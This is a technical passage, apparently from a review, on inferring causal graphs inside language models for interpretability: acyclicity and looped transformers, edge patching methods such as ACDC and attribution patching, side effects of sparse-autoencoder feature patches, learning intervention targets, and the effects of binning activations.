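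In another experiment, the task was to predict people's professions from biographies without relying on gender. CircuitLasso identified useful features seven to eight times faster than SHIFT on three models, and accuracy after retraining was about one percentage point higher (96.9% against 96.0% on Gemma-2-9B, for example). This supports using regression to find relevant features quickly, but all the features came from a single layer, so the experiment didn't involve arrows between features.

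### When the graph is acyclic

All of this relies on the graph having no cycles, which depends on what the nodes are. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes choosing node granularity as an early step in finding a circuit, before searching for important connections. That choice can also determine whether a computation order exists.

The graph is acyclic if each node is a quantity at one depth of a single forward pass, as attention heads, MLP outputs, neurons and SAE features are. Averaging over the positions of a fixed prompt, as CircuitLasso does, keeps it acyclic. Attention moves information between positions, but every arrow still leads to a later stage of the computation.

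Merging nodes from different depths can create a cycle. If A₁ → B → A₂ and a researcher combines A₁ and A₂ into one node, A, the graph contains both A → B and B → A. This could happen with the "-self" features, since it would be natural to merge the versions in layers 8 to 12 into a single concept. If the version in layer 10 influences a hunger feature in layer 11, which influences the version in layer 12, the merged graph has a cycle. A method that bans cycles would have to delete one of the two arrows, even though both are real.

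*Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (Yvernes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) studies graphs whose nodes are groups of variables, with an arrow from one group to another if any member of the first is a parent of any member of the second. Earlier work on these graphs rejected groupings that produced cycles. Yvernes and colleagues allow them and give rules for deciding which causal conclusions hold in every acyclic graph that fits the grouped one. Their method takes the grouped graph as given and doesn't learn it from data. An intervention on a group sets all its members, so setting A means overwriting both A₁ and A₂, which cuts the arrow from B. Patching only A₁ is a different experiment, so a researcher who works with merged concepts needs to say which one they ran.

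Grouping variables can also remove cycles. *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles* (Madaleno, Pereira and Markham, 2026) shows how to learn an acyclic graph over groups of variables when the graph over individual variables has cycles. The method needs only observational data, but it assumes linear relationships and non-Gaussian noise.

Text generation creates a different kind of loop because generated tokens go back into the first layer. If the researcher pools each component's activations over positions, the last layer can influence the first, but CircuitLasso's fixed block of zeros would exclude that arrow from the graph.

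The solution is to unroll the graph in time, giving each module a separate node at each generation step. Every arrow then runs forwards in depth or in time. With 24 modules and 100 generated tokens, the graph has 2,400 nodes, although a researcher could assume that the same pattern of arrows repeats at every step. Alternatively, they could run the model once over the finished text. A patch in that run can't change the tokens that follow, so there is no loop, but the graph will miss any influence that passes through the choice of tokens.

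### Looped models

Some newer language models, called looped models, feed the output of a block of layers back into the start of the same block within a single forward pass. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) distinguishes this from generating more tokens, because the extra computation adds depth without lengthening the text. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives the effective depth as the number of layers that run once, plus the number of looped layers times the number of loops. A graph with one node per physical layer has cycles because the looped block feeds into itself.

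Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, avoid cycles by "virtual unrolling", which treats each use of a layer as a separate node. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, so it has 192 virtual layers. Huginn-0125 has 68, because two layers at each end run once and they looped the four in the middle 16 times. The unrolled graph has a known order, so regression applies as before.

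Recording the data takes more care. Wang and Reid warn that a standard activation recorder keeps only the last loop's values and gives no error message. The data set would look complete, but the missing values from earlier loops would be hidden common causes of all the recorded ones.

The timing of an intervention also matters. Wang and Reid found that each loop in Ouro tends to reconstruct the original content, so they had to repeat an edit in every remaining loop to make it last. In Huginn, edits worked only within a window of about two loops. A graph with a single node for all the uses of a layer couldn't represent either result.

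In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of separate loops doing separate work. They trained a four-layer block, looped eight times, to start at one of 16 points on a ring and follow a given number of links. Linear probes detected the intermediate points one after another over successive loops. To test whether the model used these points, they replaced its state after a chosen loop with the state from a prompt with the same links but a different starting point, then ran the remaining loops. They concluded that the answer depends on these intermediate states.

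*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) reports that one block, with the same weights on every loop, can carry out different algorithms on different loops, depending on the state it receives. A linear regression that pools the loops as repeated observations of the same mechanism could average these behaviours and describe none of them well.

### Learning graphs with cycles

If a researcher can't unroll the system, they can use a method that learns cyclic graphs, such as *SCOUT* (Turkoglu, Sethuraman and Fekri, 2026). It models the nodes as X = f(X) + ε, where ε is independent noise, and treats each row of data as a snapshot of a system that has settled into equilibrium. The likelihood must include the determinant that dropped out when the order was known, because with cycles it is not always 1. SCOUT requires a unique equilibrium for every value of the noise. It guarantees this by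 making f contractive, which means that applying f to two different states always brings them closer together.

SCOUT learns from imperfect interventions and doesn't require their targets as input. Under conditions that include unlimited data and no hidden common causes, its best-scoring graph belongs to the true graph's equivalence class. Turkoglu and colleagues tested it on simulated ten-node graphs, with one experiment per node and 1,000 rows per experiment. It recovered the graph almost perfectly in eight of nine settings. With 70 nodes, it still identified every target when the interventions shifted a node's average value. When the interventions reversed a node's response to its parents, SCOUT scored only 0.26 to 0.61 for target recovery, where 1 is perfect.

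Feedback also makes interventions harder to interpret. Suppose X is half of Y plus noise, and Y is half of X plus noise. Steering that adds 1 to X's equation raises X by 1.33 and Y by 0.67 once the feedback settles. A perfect intervention that raises X by 1 raises Y by 0.5, which is the direct effect. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that setting X removes X's own equation, so Y no longer affects X. Experiments are still less informative in cyclic graphs than in acyclic ones. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) notes that some interventions in cyclic graphs neither reveal an arrow nor show its direction.

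An equilibrium model might suit some looped transformers. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four of them for up to 128 loops in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. In Huginn-0125, a modified Llama and Parcae, each layer's activations quickly settled to a fixed point, while Ouro's kept drifting. A cyclic graph could compactly describe the final state of the first three. SCOUT's other assumptions fit less well, because a looped transformer has no independent noise at each node.

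Cyclic methods are most useful in fields such as genetics, where an experimenter may see only the settled state of a cell. A researcher studying a looped transformer can record every loop separately, and so has little reason to give up the known order of the unrolled graph when learning its arrows.

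## The case for testing each edge by patching

Structure learning and regression both infer arrows from how recorded values vary together. In a neural network, a researcher can instead cut one connection, let everything else run, and measure what changes. On this view, researchers don't need to infer the graph statistically, because the architecture lists the possible connections and an experiment on each one shows how much it matters. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, similarly describes circuit discovery as keeping the edges that make the network worse at the task when researchers interfere with them.

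### Separating direct effects from indirect ones

Patching a node reveals its descendants but not which of them are its children. Suppose raising A by 1 raises both B and C by 2. C might copy B, which gives the chain A → B → C, or it might depend directly on A and not on B. Patching A gives the same result either way.

Outside neural networks, the usual remedy is to hold B constant while varying A. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004) point out in *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* that this scales badly, because the experimenter has to hold every other variable constant and may have to repeat the experiment for every combination of their values. For ten genes with three levels of activity, that could take 295,245 experiments.

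In a network, holding the other nodes constant is easy. The researcher has a recording of every activation on the unmodified prompt, and can write those values back while changing A. This is the idea behind path patching, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used to find GPT-2 small's circuit for the indirect-object task. To test the edge from a sender to a receiver, the researcher does the following:

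1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted one, and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's corrupted value and all other attention heads frozen at their original values. Record the value that the receiver would now take.
3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver to that recorded value, and measure the change in the output.

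This recipe lets the MLPs recompute, so a route from the sender through an MLP to the receiver counts as part of the direct edge. If MLPs are nodes in the graph, the researcher has to freeze them as well. Each test also covers only the values that occur on one pair of prompts, so the researcher needs many pairs to see how an edge behaves.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths by giving each path its own copy of the input. In a two-layer network where each layer adds its output to the stream, the output is

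f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

The four copies of x are normally identical. Corrupting only x₃ changes what the second layer receives from the first, but not what the first layer contributes directly to the output. Ordinary causal discovery has no such experiment; a biologist who switches off a gene, for example, switches it off for every gene that depends on it.

Path patching can also measure how much a proposed graph leaves out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a standard account of how a small transformer repeats a sequence from earlier in its input. In this account, one attention head records at each token which token came before it, and heads in the next layer use that record to find what to copy. The paths in this account explained 28.2% of the effect of those later heads. Adding more paths raised the figure to 48.6%.

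### ACDC

Testing edges by hand is slow. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it does the following for every incoming edge:

1. Replace what the node reads through that edge with the value from a corrupted prompt.
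2. Measure how much further this moves the predictions from those of the unmodified network. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise.
3. If the increase is below a threshold τ, cut the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

The cuts accumulate, so ACDC tests each edge in a network that has already lost every edge cut so far.

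ACDC's best-known result concerns prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in their circuit. This shows that ACDC's selections were accurate but not that it found every edge, and the manual circuit may itself have errors.

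### Approximating patches with gradients

ACDC needs at least one forward pass per edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced, estimates the effects of all the edges from two forward passes and one backward pass:

effect of an edge ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

Here e is the value the receiver normally gets from the sender, e′ is that value on the corrupted prompt, and L measures task performance. A receiver adds up its inputs, so all the edges into it share one gradient and a single backward pass is enough. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest estimates.

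On two of three tasks, EAP agreed better than ACDC with circuits that people had found by hand, even though it approximates patching poorly. On the one task where Syed and colleagues compared EAP with patching edge by edge, EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were about twice as large on average. Agreement with circuits found by hand is therefore weak evidence that a method measures edges correctly. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most edges and ACDC to test the rest.

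EAP also fails completely when L is the KL divergence. In the unmodified network the divergence is at its minimum, zero, so every gradient is zero. The same problem arises when L is the square of an activation that patching moves from 0 to 1. The true change in L is 1, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so EAP's estimate is 0. EAP-ig averages the gradient over several points between the two values. With ten evenly spaced points from 0.1 to 1, its estimate is 1.1.

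Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in gradient estimates for single components comes from nonlinearities further downstream, not from the patched component itself. They add a second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H contains the second derivatives of L. In the example above, this gives exactly 1. The ratio of this term to the original estimate also indicates when that estimate is unreliable. When the ratio is near 1, the estimate may even have the wrong sign. Applying the correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

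### Edge-level methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use these methods on models with several billion parameters. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies EAP-ig to Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, and keeps the smallest circuit that closes at least 85% of the performance gap between corrupted and clean prompts. Other work speeds up exact patching. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first discards attention heads that look irrelevant, 56% of them on average, which makes path patching on the rest 60–93% faster. *MechRL* (2026) describes a policy trained by reinforcement learning to choose which edges of GPT-2 small to remove.

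CircuitLasso roughly matched EAP-ig on small synthetic circuits, and a variant of EAP-ig has the best average score on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery. But EAP-ig did much worse than ACDC when *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared them directly. The model had to copy a target word from a prompt that contained five random words, the target, ten other words and then the first five again. The table gives the accuracy of the circuits for four Pythia models.

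| Model | ACDC | EAP-ig, same number of edges | EAP-ig, more edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.49 (2× as many) |
| Pythia-410M | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.58 (3×) |
| Pythia-1B | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.58 (3×) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.60 (5×) |

EAP-ig scores each edge separately, so its top-ranked edges may not join up into a working path from input to output. ACDC avoids this by checking after every cut that the remaining network still works. The evidence comes from only one task, but a researcher who wants a small circuit has reason to test EAP-ig's selection with real patches.

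### Edges between features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) apply the gradient approach to SAE features. They treat each feature and each SAE's reconstruction error as a node. They estimate every node's effect on the output with integrated gradients, discard nodes whose effect falls below a threshold, then do the same for edges with a separate threshold.

On subject–verb agreement, feature circuits of about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and circuits of about 500 nodes for most of Gemma-2-2B's. Explaining half of the performance with neurons took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. The comparison favours the feature circuits because they include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector and can carry much more information than a neuron. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the models. Marks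 and colleagues also excluded the first third of each circuit from the evaluation, because early features respond to specific words that differ between training and test prompts.

Their faithfulness test replaces the nodes outside the circuit with averages and lets those inside interact freely. It therefore supports the choice of nodes but doesn't check the edges between them.

A replication on GPT-2 small raises doubts about how informative the edges are. In a LessWrong post, David describes using the method to explain why the model completed five prompts as it did. For each prompt, David looked at the feature with the largest estimated effect on the output. Only two of the five features matched the model's top prediction, such as a closing bracket after "Copyright (C". Even for those two, the strongest incoming edges came from features with no clear meaning or from a feature for casual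 exclamations.

The sample is only five prompts, and the result is about whether a person can follow the graph, so an edge from an obscure feature may still be real. David blames SAEs that describe each layer separately and expects features fitted across layers to work better.

The post also explains that a plain derivative of C with respect to A includes any influence that passes through B, so the researcher has to subtract the effect along the path A → B → C to estimate the direct edge from A to C. With more layers in between, there are more paths to subtract.

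### How many experiments a graph needs

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, for a total of 156 nodes. The table compares the number of edges with the number of experiments that Eberhardt and colleagues proved sufficient to identify any DAG with 156 nodes.

| Approach | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Randomise many nodes at once | 8 |
| Randomise one node at a time | 155 |
| Patch every edge between the 156 nodes | 11,298 |
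| Patch every edge in ACDC's graph | 32,491 |

ACDC's graph is larger because it includes the network's input and output and splits each head's input into three parts. Syed and colleagues say that the computation ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes, but the number of edges grows only with the square of the number of nodes.

The 155 is the N − 1 in the title of the 2004 paper, and the 8 comes from *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012). Each node gets a different eight-digit binary number, and experiment k randomises the nodes whose kth digit is 1. Any two nodes differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises exactly one of them. If the two are adjacent, that experiment shows which way the arrow points. With a suitable choice of numbers, the eight experiments also show which pairs are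 adjacent.

These figures are not directly comparable with the edge counts. An experiment in the first two rows means unlimited data from one set of interventions, whereas an edge patch is one run on one pair of prompts. Patching every edge in ACDC's graph on 100 pairs takes over three million runs. The bounds also assume faithfulness, no hidden common causes, no cycles, and perfect knowledge of which variables are independent in each experiment.

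If all that held in a network, no experiments would be necessary, because unmodified data would show which nodes are adjacent and the computation order would give the arrows' directions. Eberhardt and colleagues say that their bounds do not apply when prior knowledge rules out some graphs. They also proved that holding variables fixed never reduces the number of experiments needed in the worst case. Path patching is useful because real data are limited, some variables are missing from the graph, and a node's parents fully determine its value. It measures an edge directly, without any test of independence.

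### How the result depends on the experiment

An edge's measured effect depends on the metric and on the value patched in. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC missed heads that push GPT-2 small away from the right answer. If the metric is the model's preference for the right answer, cutting such a head's edges improves the score, so ACDC removes them. When the metric was KL divergence, ACDC kept them only at very low thresholds. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, ACDC did poorly when it patched in values from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros.

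The choice of prompts matters too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of circuits on variants of the indirect-object task. An EAP circuit found on prompts with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on similar prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three. Because the circuit barely works even on the kind of prompt it was found on, we can infer little from this comparison about how GPT-2 handles either kind, including whether it uses a different mechanism for each.

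*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is more informative because its circuits work well. The researchers varied only how common the words in the copying task were. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models under five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed control), three times each with new words, which produced 75 circuits.

Circuits from different bands shared 37% to 76% of their combined edges, depending on the model. Repeated extractions from the same band shared only slightly more, 38% to 79%. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three extractions from a band, yet a circuit from one extraction was about as accurate on another extraction's test data as on its own.

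The researchers then tested edges that ACDC had selected for only one band by adding them to the edges common to every condition. This improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on the original band. The original band's small advantage was no longer significant when they replaced activations with averages instead of values from corrupted prompts. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all the accuracy of the full circuits.

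The tests could detect different mechanisms where they existed. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule. The circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function. However, the Pythia circuits combine all token positions, so the tests could have missed a difference confined to particular positions.

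The study also shows that a lenient evaluation can hide missing edges. When the researchers kept every outgoing connection from any node with at least one selected edge, the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. Marks and colleagues' node-based test is similarly lenient.

Defenders of edge patching can reply that any causal effect depends on what is being compared, and that structure learning also depends on the prompts, the bins and the penalty. This reply works for the effect of a single edge, which is well defined once the researcher states the prompts, the replacement value and the metric. It doesn't justify calling the resulting circuit the network's graph.

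Redundancy is probably a large part of the problem. Suppose A and B are both parents of C, and either is enough to keep C on. If ACDC tests A → C first, cutting it changes nothing, so ACDC removes it and then has to keep B → C. If it tests B → C first, it keeps A → C instead. The causal graph contains both edges, so ACDC misses one in either order.

### One output or every node

ACDC and EAP keep edges that matter for one output on one task, whereas structure learning looks for every dependence among the nodes. If A strongly affects C but C has no influence on the answer, ACDC removes A → C. Other components may also compensate for a cut edge, which makes a real edge look unimportant.

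A researcher can avoid both problems by measuring the change in C instead of the output. This takes less computation than it might seem to, because with everything else frozen, only C needs to run again, with A's contribution to its input swapped. GPT-2 small's heads have about 72 possible parents on average and its MLPs about 84, so measuring all 11,298 direct effects on one pair of prompts takes roughly as much computation as 70 to 85 forward passes.

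The researcher would still need a threshold, as Bleher did, to keep the graph sparse, and confidence intervals to show how much the average effects depend on the sample of prompts. Separate effects also don't show how a node's parents combine. The researcher could therefore use edge patches, including joint ones, to choose each node's parents, and then fit a regression or multi-logit model to describe how the node depends on them together.

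## Whether a patch changes only its target

Methods that learn from patches assume that each patch replaces only the labelled node's mechanism. The penalised likelihood, for example, leaves a patched row out of the patched node's own regression but keeps it for every other node. The assumption is safe for an attention head or a whole layer, because its output is a block of numbers and the code overwrites exactly that block. A feature, however, is a direction in a vector that thousands of features share, so changing one feature can change the readings of others.

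### Overlapping features

Suppose features A and B have unit-length directions with a cosine similarity of 0.3, and the SAE measures each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction. Raising A by 5 then adds 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 to B's measured value. If B was at 0 and the boundary between its low and high bins is at 1, B moves from low to high. If the data are labelled as an intervention on A alone, the learning algorithm can account for this change only with an arrow A → B, which is false. Patching B shifts A's measured value in the same way, which also suggests an arrow B → A.

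If the features come from the same layer, the computation order rules out both arrows, but the error remains because B's regression on earlier layers includes rows in which the patch determined B's level.

Most SAEs read a feature along an encoder direction that is separate from its decoder direction. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) show in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that each unit of A in these SAEs shifts B's score by the dot product of B's encoder direction and A's decoder direction. This effect is not symmetric, so patching A may change B even if patching B doesn't change A. The SAE can also hide the shift, because its nonlinearity sets negative scores to zero. If B's score is −1, a shift of 1.5 raises B's reading from 0 to only 0.5.

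In their experiments, SAEs with constrained architectures reduced overlap selectively, among features that are active together. A patch can activate A on a prompt where it would never naturally appear alongside B, and separating such a pair would have done little to reduce the training loss. Large patches make the interference worse. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) notes that some experiments multiply feature values by up to 15. Multiplying A by 15, from 5 to 75, would add 21 to B's reading.

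*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) looked for signs of overlap by steering 300 features in each of four language models and counting how many features in a later layer changed. In GPT-2 small, steering a feature tended to change more later features when its direction had close neighbours (a rank correlation of 0.47). In Pythia-70M, the geometry of the directions barely predicted this count. The count is only an upper limit on side effects, because it also includes the real effects a feature may have on many later features.

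A researcher can measure a patch's side effects within the patched layer, rather than estimate them, by running the SAE's encoder on the patched activation. This gives every feature's new reading before any later layer has run. Each feature that changed level can then be listed as an additional target, and the row left out of that feature's regression too. Biologists have no equivalent way to list the genes that a treatment directly affected.

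A patch can also miss its target. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) trained SAEs on a small network whose true features were known. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 latents that matched a true feature's direction never fired when that feature was present. In a degraded SAE, 17 of 22 never did. Setting such a latent to zero changes nothing, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the concept has no children.

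### The part of the activation that the SAE leaves out

A feature patch can either keep the SAE's reconstruction error or drop it. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) describes adding only the decoded change to the original activation, which keeps the error and the other features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes setting the feature's value inside the SAE and decoding again. If the decoded vector then replaces the activation, the patch also removes the reconstruction error.

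Dropping the SAE's reconstruction error is itself an intervention, and would change the later layers even if the patch set a feature to the value it already had. Marks and colleagues found that removing the error from the residual stream severely disrupted their models. A learner that compares such patches with unmodified runs will attribute the disruption to whichever feature the researcher patched. Inserting the SAE into the unpatched runs as well makes the comparison fair, but the graph then describes the network with the SAE inserted, not the original network.

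Keeping the error is usually better, but the error is not just noise. Duan cites work by Engels and colleagues in which the original activation predicted a substantial part of the error. Part of the error may also belong to the patched feature. SAEs trained with a lasso-style penalty tend to underestimate how strongly features are active, and when Bal refitted the strengths in one such SAE, they rose by 22.5%. A feature recorded as 4 might therefore have a true strength of 4.9. Subtracting 4 would leave 0.9 behind, and this remainder would still depend on the prompt, so the intended perfect intervention would be imperfect. In an SAE that instead keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, refitting changed the strengths by only 0.05%.

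### Values the network would never produce

Even a patch that touches only its target can put the network into a state that no prompt would cause. Grant and colleagues tested how common this is with three methods:

- They added the average difference between two conditions to an activation.
- They replaced activations with an SAE's reconstructions, without editing any feature.
- They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation that gives a hypothesised variable its own coordinates, then swaps those coordinates between prompts.

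They compared patched and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They stress that this does not make the methods invalid.

They also prove that some divergence is almost unavoidable when a researcher swaps single coordinates. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. If the natural activations form a convex set, every swap stays inside it only when the set is a box aligned with the coordinates.

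For causal structure learning, creating unnatural combinations of values can't be entirely a fault, because interventions are useful precisely when they break natural dependences. In Lippe and colleagues' test with an exact copy, ENCO found the right arrows only because the experimenter created combinations that never occurred in the unmodified data. Such a combination is a problem only if the later computation doesn't handle it in its usual way.

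Divergence is harmless when it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if a component responds only to the sign of a value, changing that value from 2 to 7 has no effect. Divergence is harmful when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. They built a small network with two classes, A and B, in which one unit is inactive for every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B activation switched the network's answer to A, as intended. But for one of the two class B inputs, the entire change came through the normally inactive unit. A graph learned from this patch could include an arrow for an effect that doesn't occur on natural inputs.

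A patch can cause harm that appears only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same patch gave the expected answer until a separate context value passed 0.75, when the answer changed to a third class. Without the patch, the value would have had to pass 1 for that class to win. Testing on a few prompts could easily miss this.

They address divergence by penalising it when training DAS. For each swap, they average natural activations that already have the intended values of the hypothesised variables, and penalise the patched activation's distance from that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding a small penalty to DAS's usual training objective reduced divergence while preserving accuracy. On simulated activations, training on a version of the penalty alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for the usual objective alone.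 Accuracy was similar, and the rotation learned with the penalty transferred better to new classes. They acknowledge that the penalty may leave hidden pathways. It also requires a hypothesis about the variables and their values, so it doesn't directly help someone patching existing SAE features to discover a graph.

A simpler precaution is to flag unusual patches. The library *reward-lens* (2026) does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the mean relative to the natural spread of activations. It flags distances above 2, then classes a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output. Both rules are questionable. If the activations are Gaussian with 768 dimensions, a typical natural activation has a distance of about 28, so the library would flag nearly every activation unless it rescales the distance. The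 size of an effect also doesn't show whether it came through a hidden pathway.

Some patches stay close to natural activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering, patching and noising in Gemma 3 kept the activation's length within its natural range and its cosine with the original above 0.99. The cosine is weak evidence that the activations stayed natural, because 95% of natural pairs had a cosine of at least 0.997. A comparison with a neighbouring control position is better evidence. The interventions moved activations about as far there, but their effects on the model's stated confidence were markedly different. General disruption therefore doesn't explain the result, although a hidden pathway specific to one position still could.

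Grant and colleagues did not compare the standard replacement values, but the same reasoning applies to them. The best choice depends on the type of node:

| Replacement value | Attention head's output | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | May be far from any natural output | Natural on most prompts, because most features are usually off |
| Mean | May fall where no natural output does | Often unnatural: a feature that is 10 on 1% of prompts and otherwise 0 has a mean of 0.1 |
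| Resampled | Natural | Natural |

Resampling is the safest choice for both, but it only guarantees that the node's own value is natural. In the disc example, both coordinates came from natural activations, but their combination was still outside the disc.

### Learning the targets from data

Geneticists have long dealt with treatments that affect more than their intended target. In *Exact Bayesian structure learning from uncertain interventions*, Eaton and Murphy (2007) add a node with no incoming arrows to the graph for each intervention, and learn which ordinary nodes it points to. Their method works with categorical nodes and gives a probability for every arrow, but it can handle only about 20 nodes.

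*The interventional Bayesian Gaussian equivalent score for Bayesian causal inference* notes that a full probability table that includes the intervention as a parent can represent anything from a perfect intervention to a slight one. However, including the intervention adds parameters. A three-level node with two three-level parents needs 18 parameters, and adding one intervention that is either on or off doubles this to 36.

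On the cell-signalling data, Eaton and Murphy recovered the known target of five of the six chemicals and found that a chemical typically also affected some of its target's immediate neighbours. Squires and colleagues used a larger version of the data and suggested that it may contain no off-target effects, because their algorithm, UT-IGSP, did no better than a version that assumes known targets. Neither result is conclusive, because an unmeasured protein could make a target's neighbours look like targets themselves, and similar accuracy is only indirect evidence that off-target effects are absent.

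UT-IGSP suits patching better in one respect, because it accepts the targets the researcher already knows and searches for others. For a given node order, it builds a graph from the unmodified data. It then adds a node to an experiment's targets if the node's distribution given its parents differs between that experiment and the unmodified data. It searches for the order with the fewest arrows and targets in total. In a transformer, the order between layers is known, so much of that search is unnecessary and the main task is to test whether each node's distribution given its parents has changed.

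In simulations with 20 nodes, Squires and colleagues gave each of five experiments one known target and up to three unknown ones. UT-IGSP was the most accurate of four methods, while GIES, which treats the known targets as the only ones, became much worse as the number of unknown targets grew. The guarantee for UT-IGSP requires every change in a node's mechanism to be detectable, no matter which other nodes the test holds fixed.

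DCDI can also learn the targets. Brouillard and colleagues give each possible target in each experiment a learned probability and subtract a second penalty, proportional to the total number of targets, from the score. They prove that maximising this score identifies all the true targets and the same equivalence class of graphs as when the targets are known. This requires the same conditions as before, and also that both penalties are small enough and the researcher knows which data are unmodified. In their simulations, DCDI generally did better than UT-IGSP, except on sparse graphs with linear relationships.

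A version of the overlap example shows how DCDI could distinguish an extra target from an arrow. Suppose A is high in 50 of 100 unmodified runs, and B is high in 10% of runs whatever A's level. In 50 more runs, the researcher sets A to high, and the overlap makes B high in 90% of them. If A → B is the only explanation, B must have the same probability of being high in all 100 runs where A is high. The best-fitting probability is 0.5, which gives those runs a log-likelihood of −69.3. Making B an extra target allows a probability of 0.1 in the unmodified runs and 0.9 in the modified ones. This raises the log-likelihood to −32.5, so the extra target scores better unless its penalty is very large.

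Learning the targets can distinguish a patch that also changes B from an arrow from A to B only if A is sometimes high in unmodified runs. If it never is, both explanations fit equally well and the choice depends on the penalties. The theorem excludes that case by requiring every value to have a positive density, so unnatural replacement values also make the targets harder to learn. Learned targets don't help either if the overlap between A and B shifts B by the same amount in unmodified runs. An arrow from A to B then explains all the data, and only the computation order can rule it out.

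### Extra targets and changed mechanisms

Methods with learned targets can therefore handle a patch that changes a few extra nodes, provided that the patched and natural values overlap. A version that allows imperfect interventions is the better choice, because the perfect-intervention version of DCDI cuts every learned target off from its parents, which is right only for features that the researcher overwrote and not for those that the patch shifted.

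These methods work poorly when a patch disturbs much of the network, which can happen when the patch drops the SAE's error. Every disturbed node becomes a target with its own parameters for that experiment, so the data provide little evidence about how the node normally responds to its parents.

They also can't represent a patch that opens a hidden pathway. After such a patch, a later node C may respond to a component that it ignores on natural prompts, even though the network's weights haven't changed. Brouillard and colleagues' model allows a target to respond differently to its parents but uses the same graph for every experiment, so that graph must either leave out the new influence on C or include an arrow that is inactive on natural prompts.

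The computation order can reveal this problem. A patch at one layer can't directly overwrite a later-layer node such as C, so if the method lists C as a target, the graph is missing part of how the patch reached it. The missing part could be an omitted component, detail lost in binning or a hidden pathway. Repeating the experiment with replacement values from natural prompts helps to separate these explanations, because natural values are less likely to open a hidden pathway.

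## What binning activations does to the graph

Methods such as the multi-logit model need nodes with a few levels, so researchers who use these methods have to cut continuous activations into bins. Binning discards detail and can hide weak arrows or create ones that don't exist in the network. It also makes an instruction such as "set this node to high" ambiguous.

### A false arrow in a simple chain

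In a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ of standard normal variables where neighbours have a correlation of 0.8, X₁ and X₃ have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This correlation arises entirely through X₂, so X₁ provides no further information about X₃ once the exact value of X₂ is known.

Cutting each variable at zero records only whether it is low or high. For normal variables, a correlation of ρ becomes a correlation of (2/π) arcsin ρ between the signs, which is 0.590 for neighbours and 0.442 for the ends. If the ends were independent given whether X₂ is low or high, their correlation would be 0.590² = 0.348.

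The extra correlation arises because a high level for X₂ shows that X₂ is above zero, but not how far above. A high X₁ makes a large X₂ more likely, so when X₂ is high, X₃ is high in 82% of rows if X₁ is also high, but in only 68% if X₁ is low.

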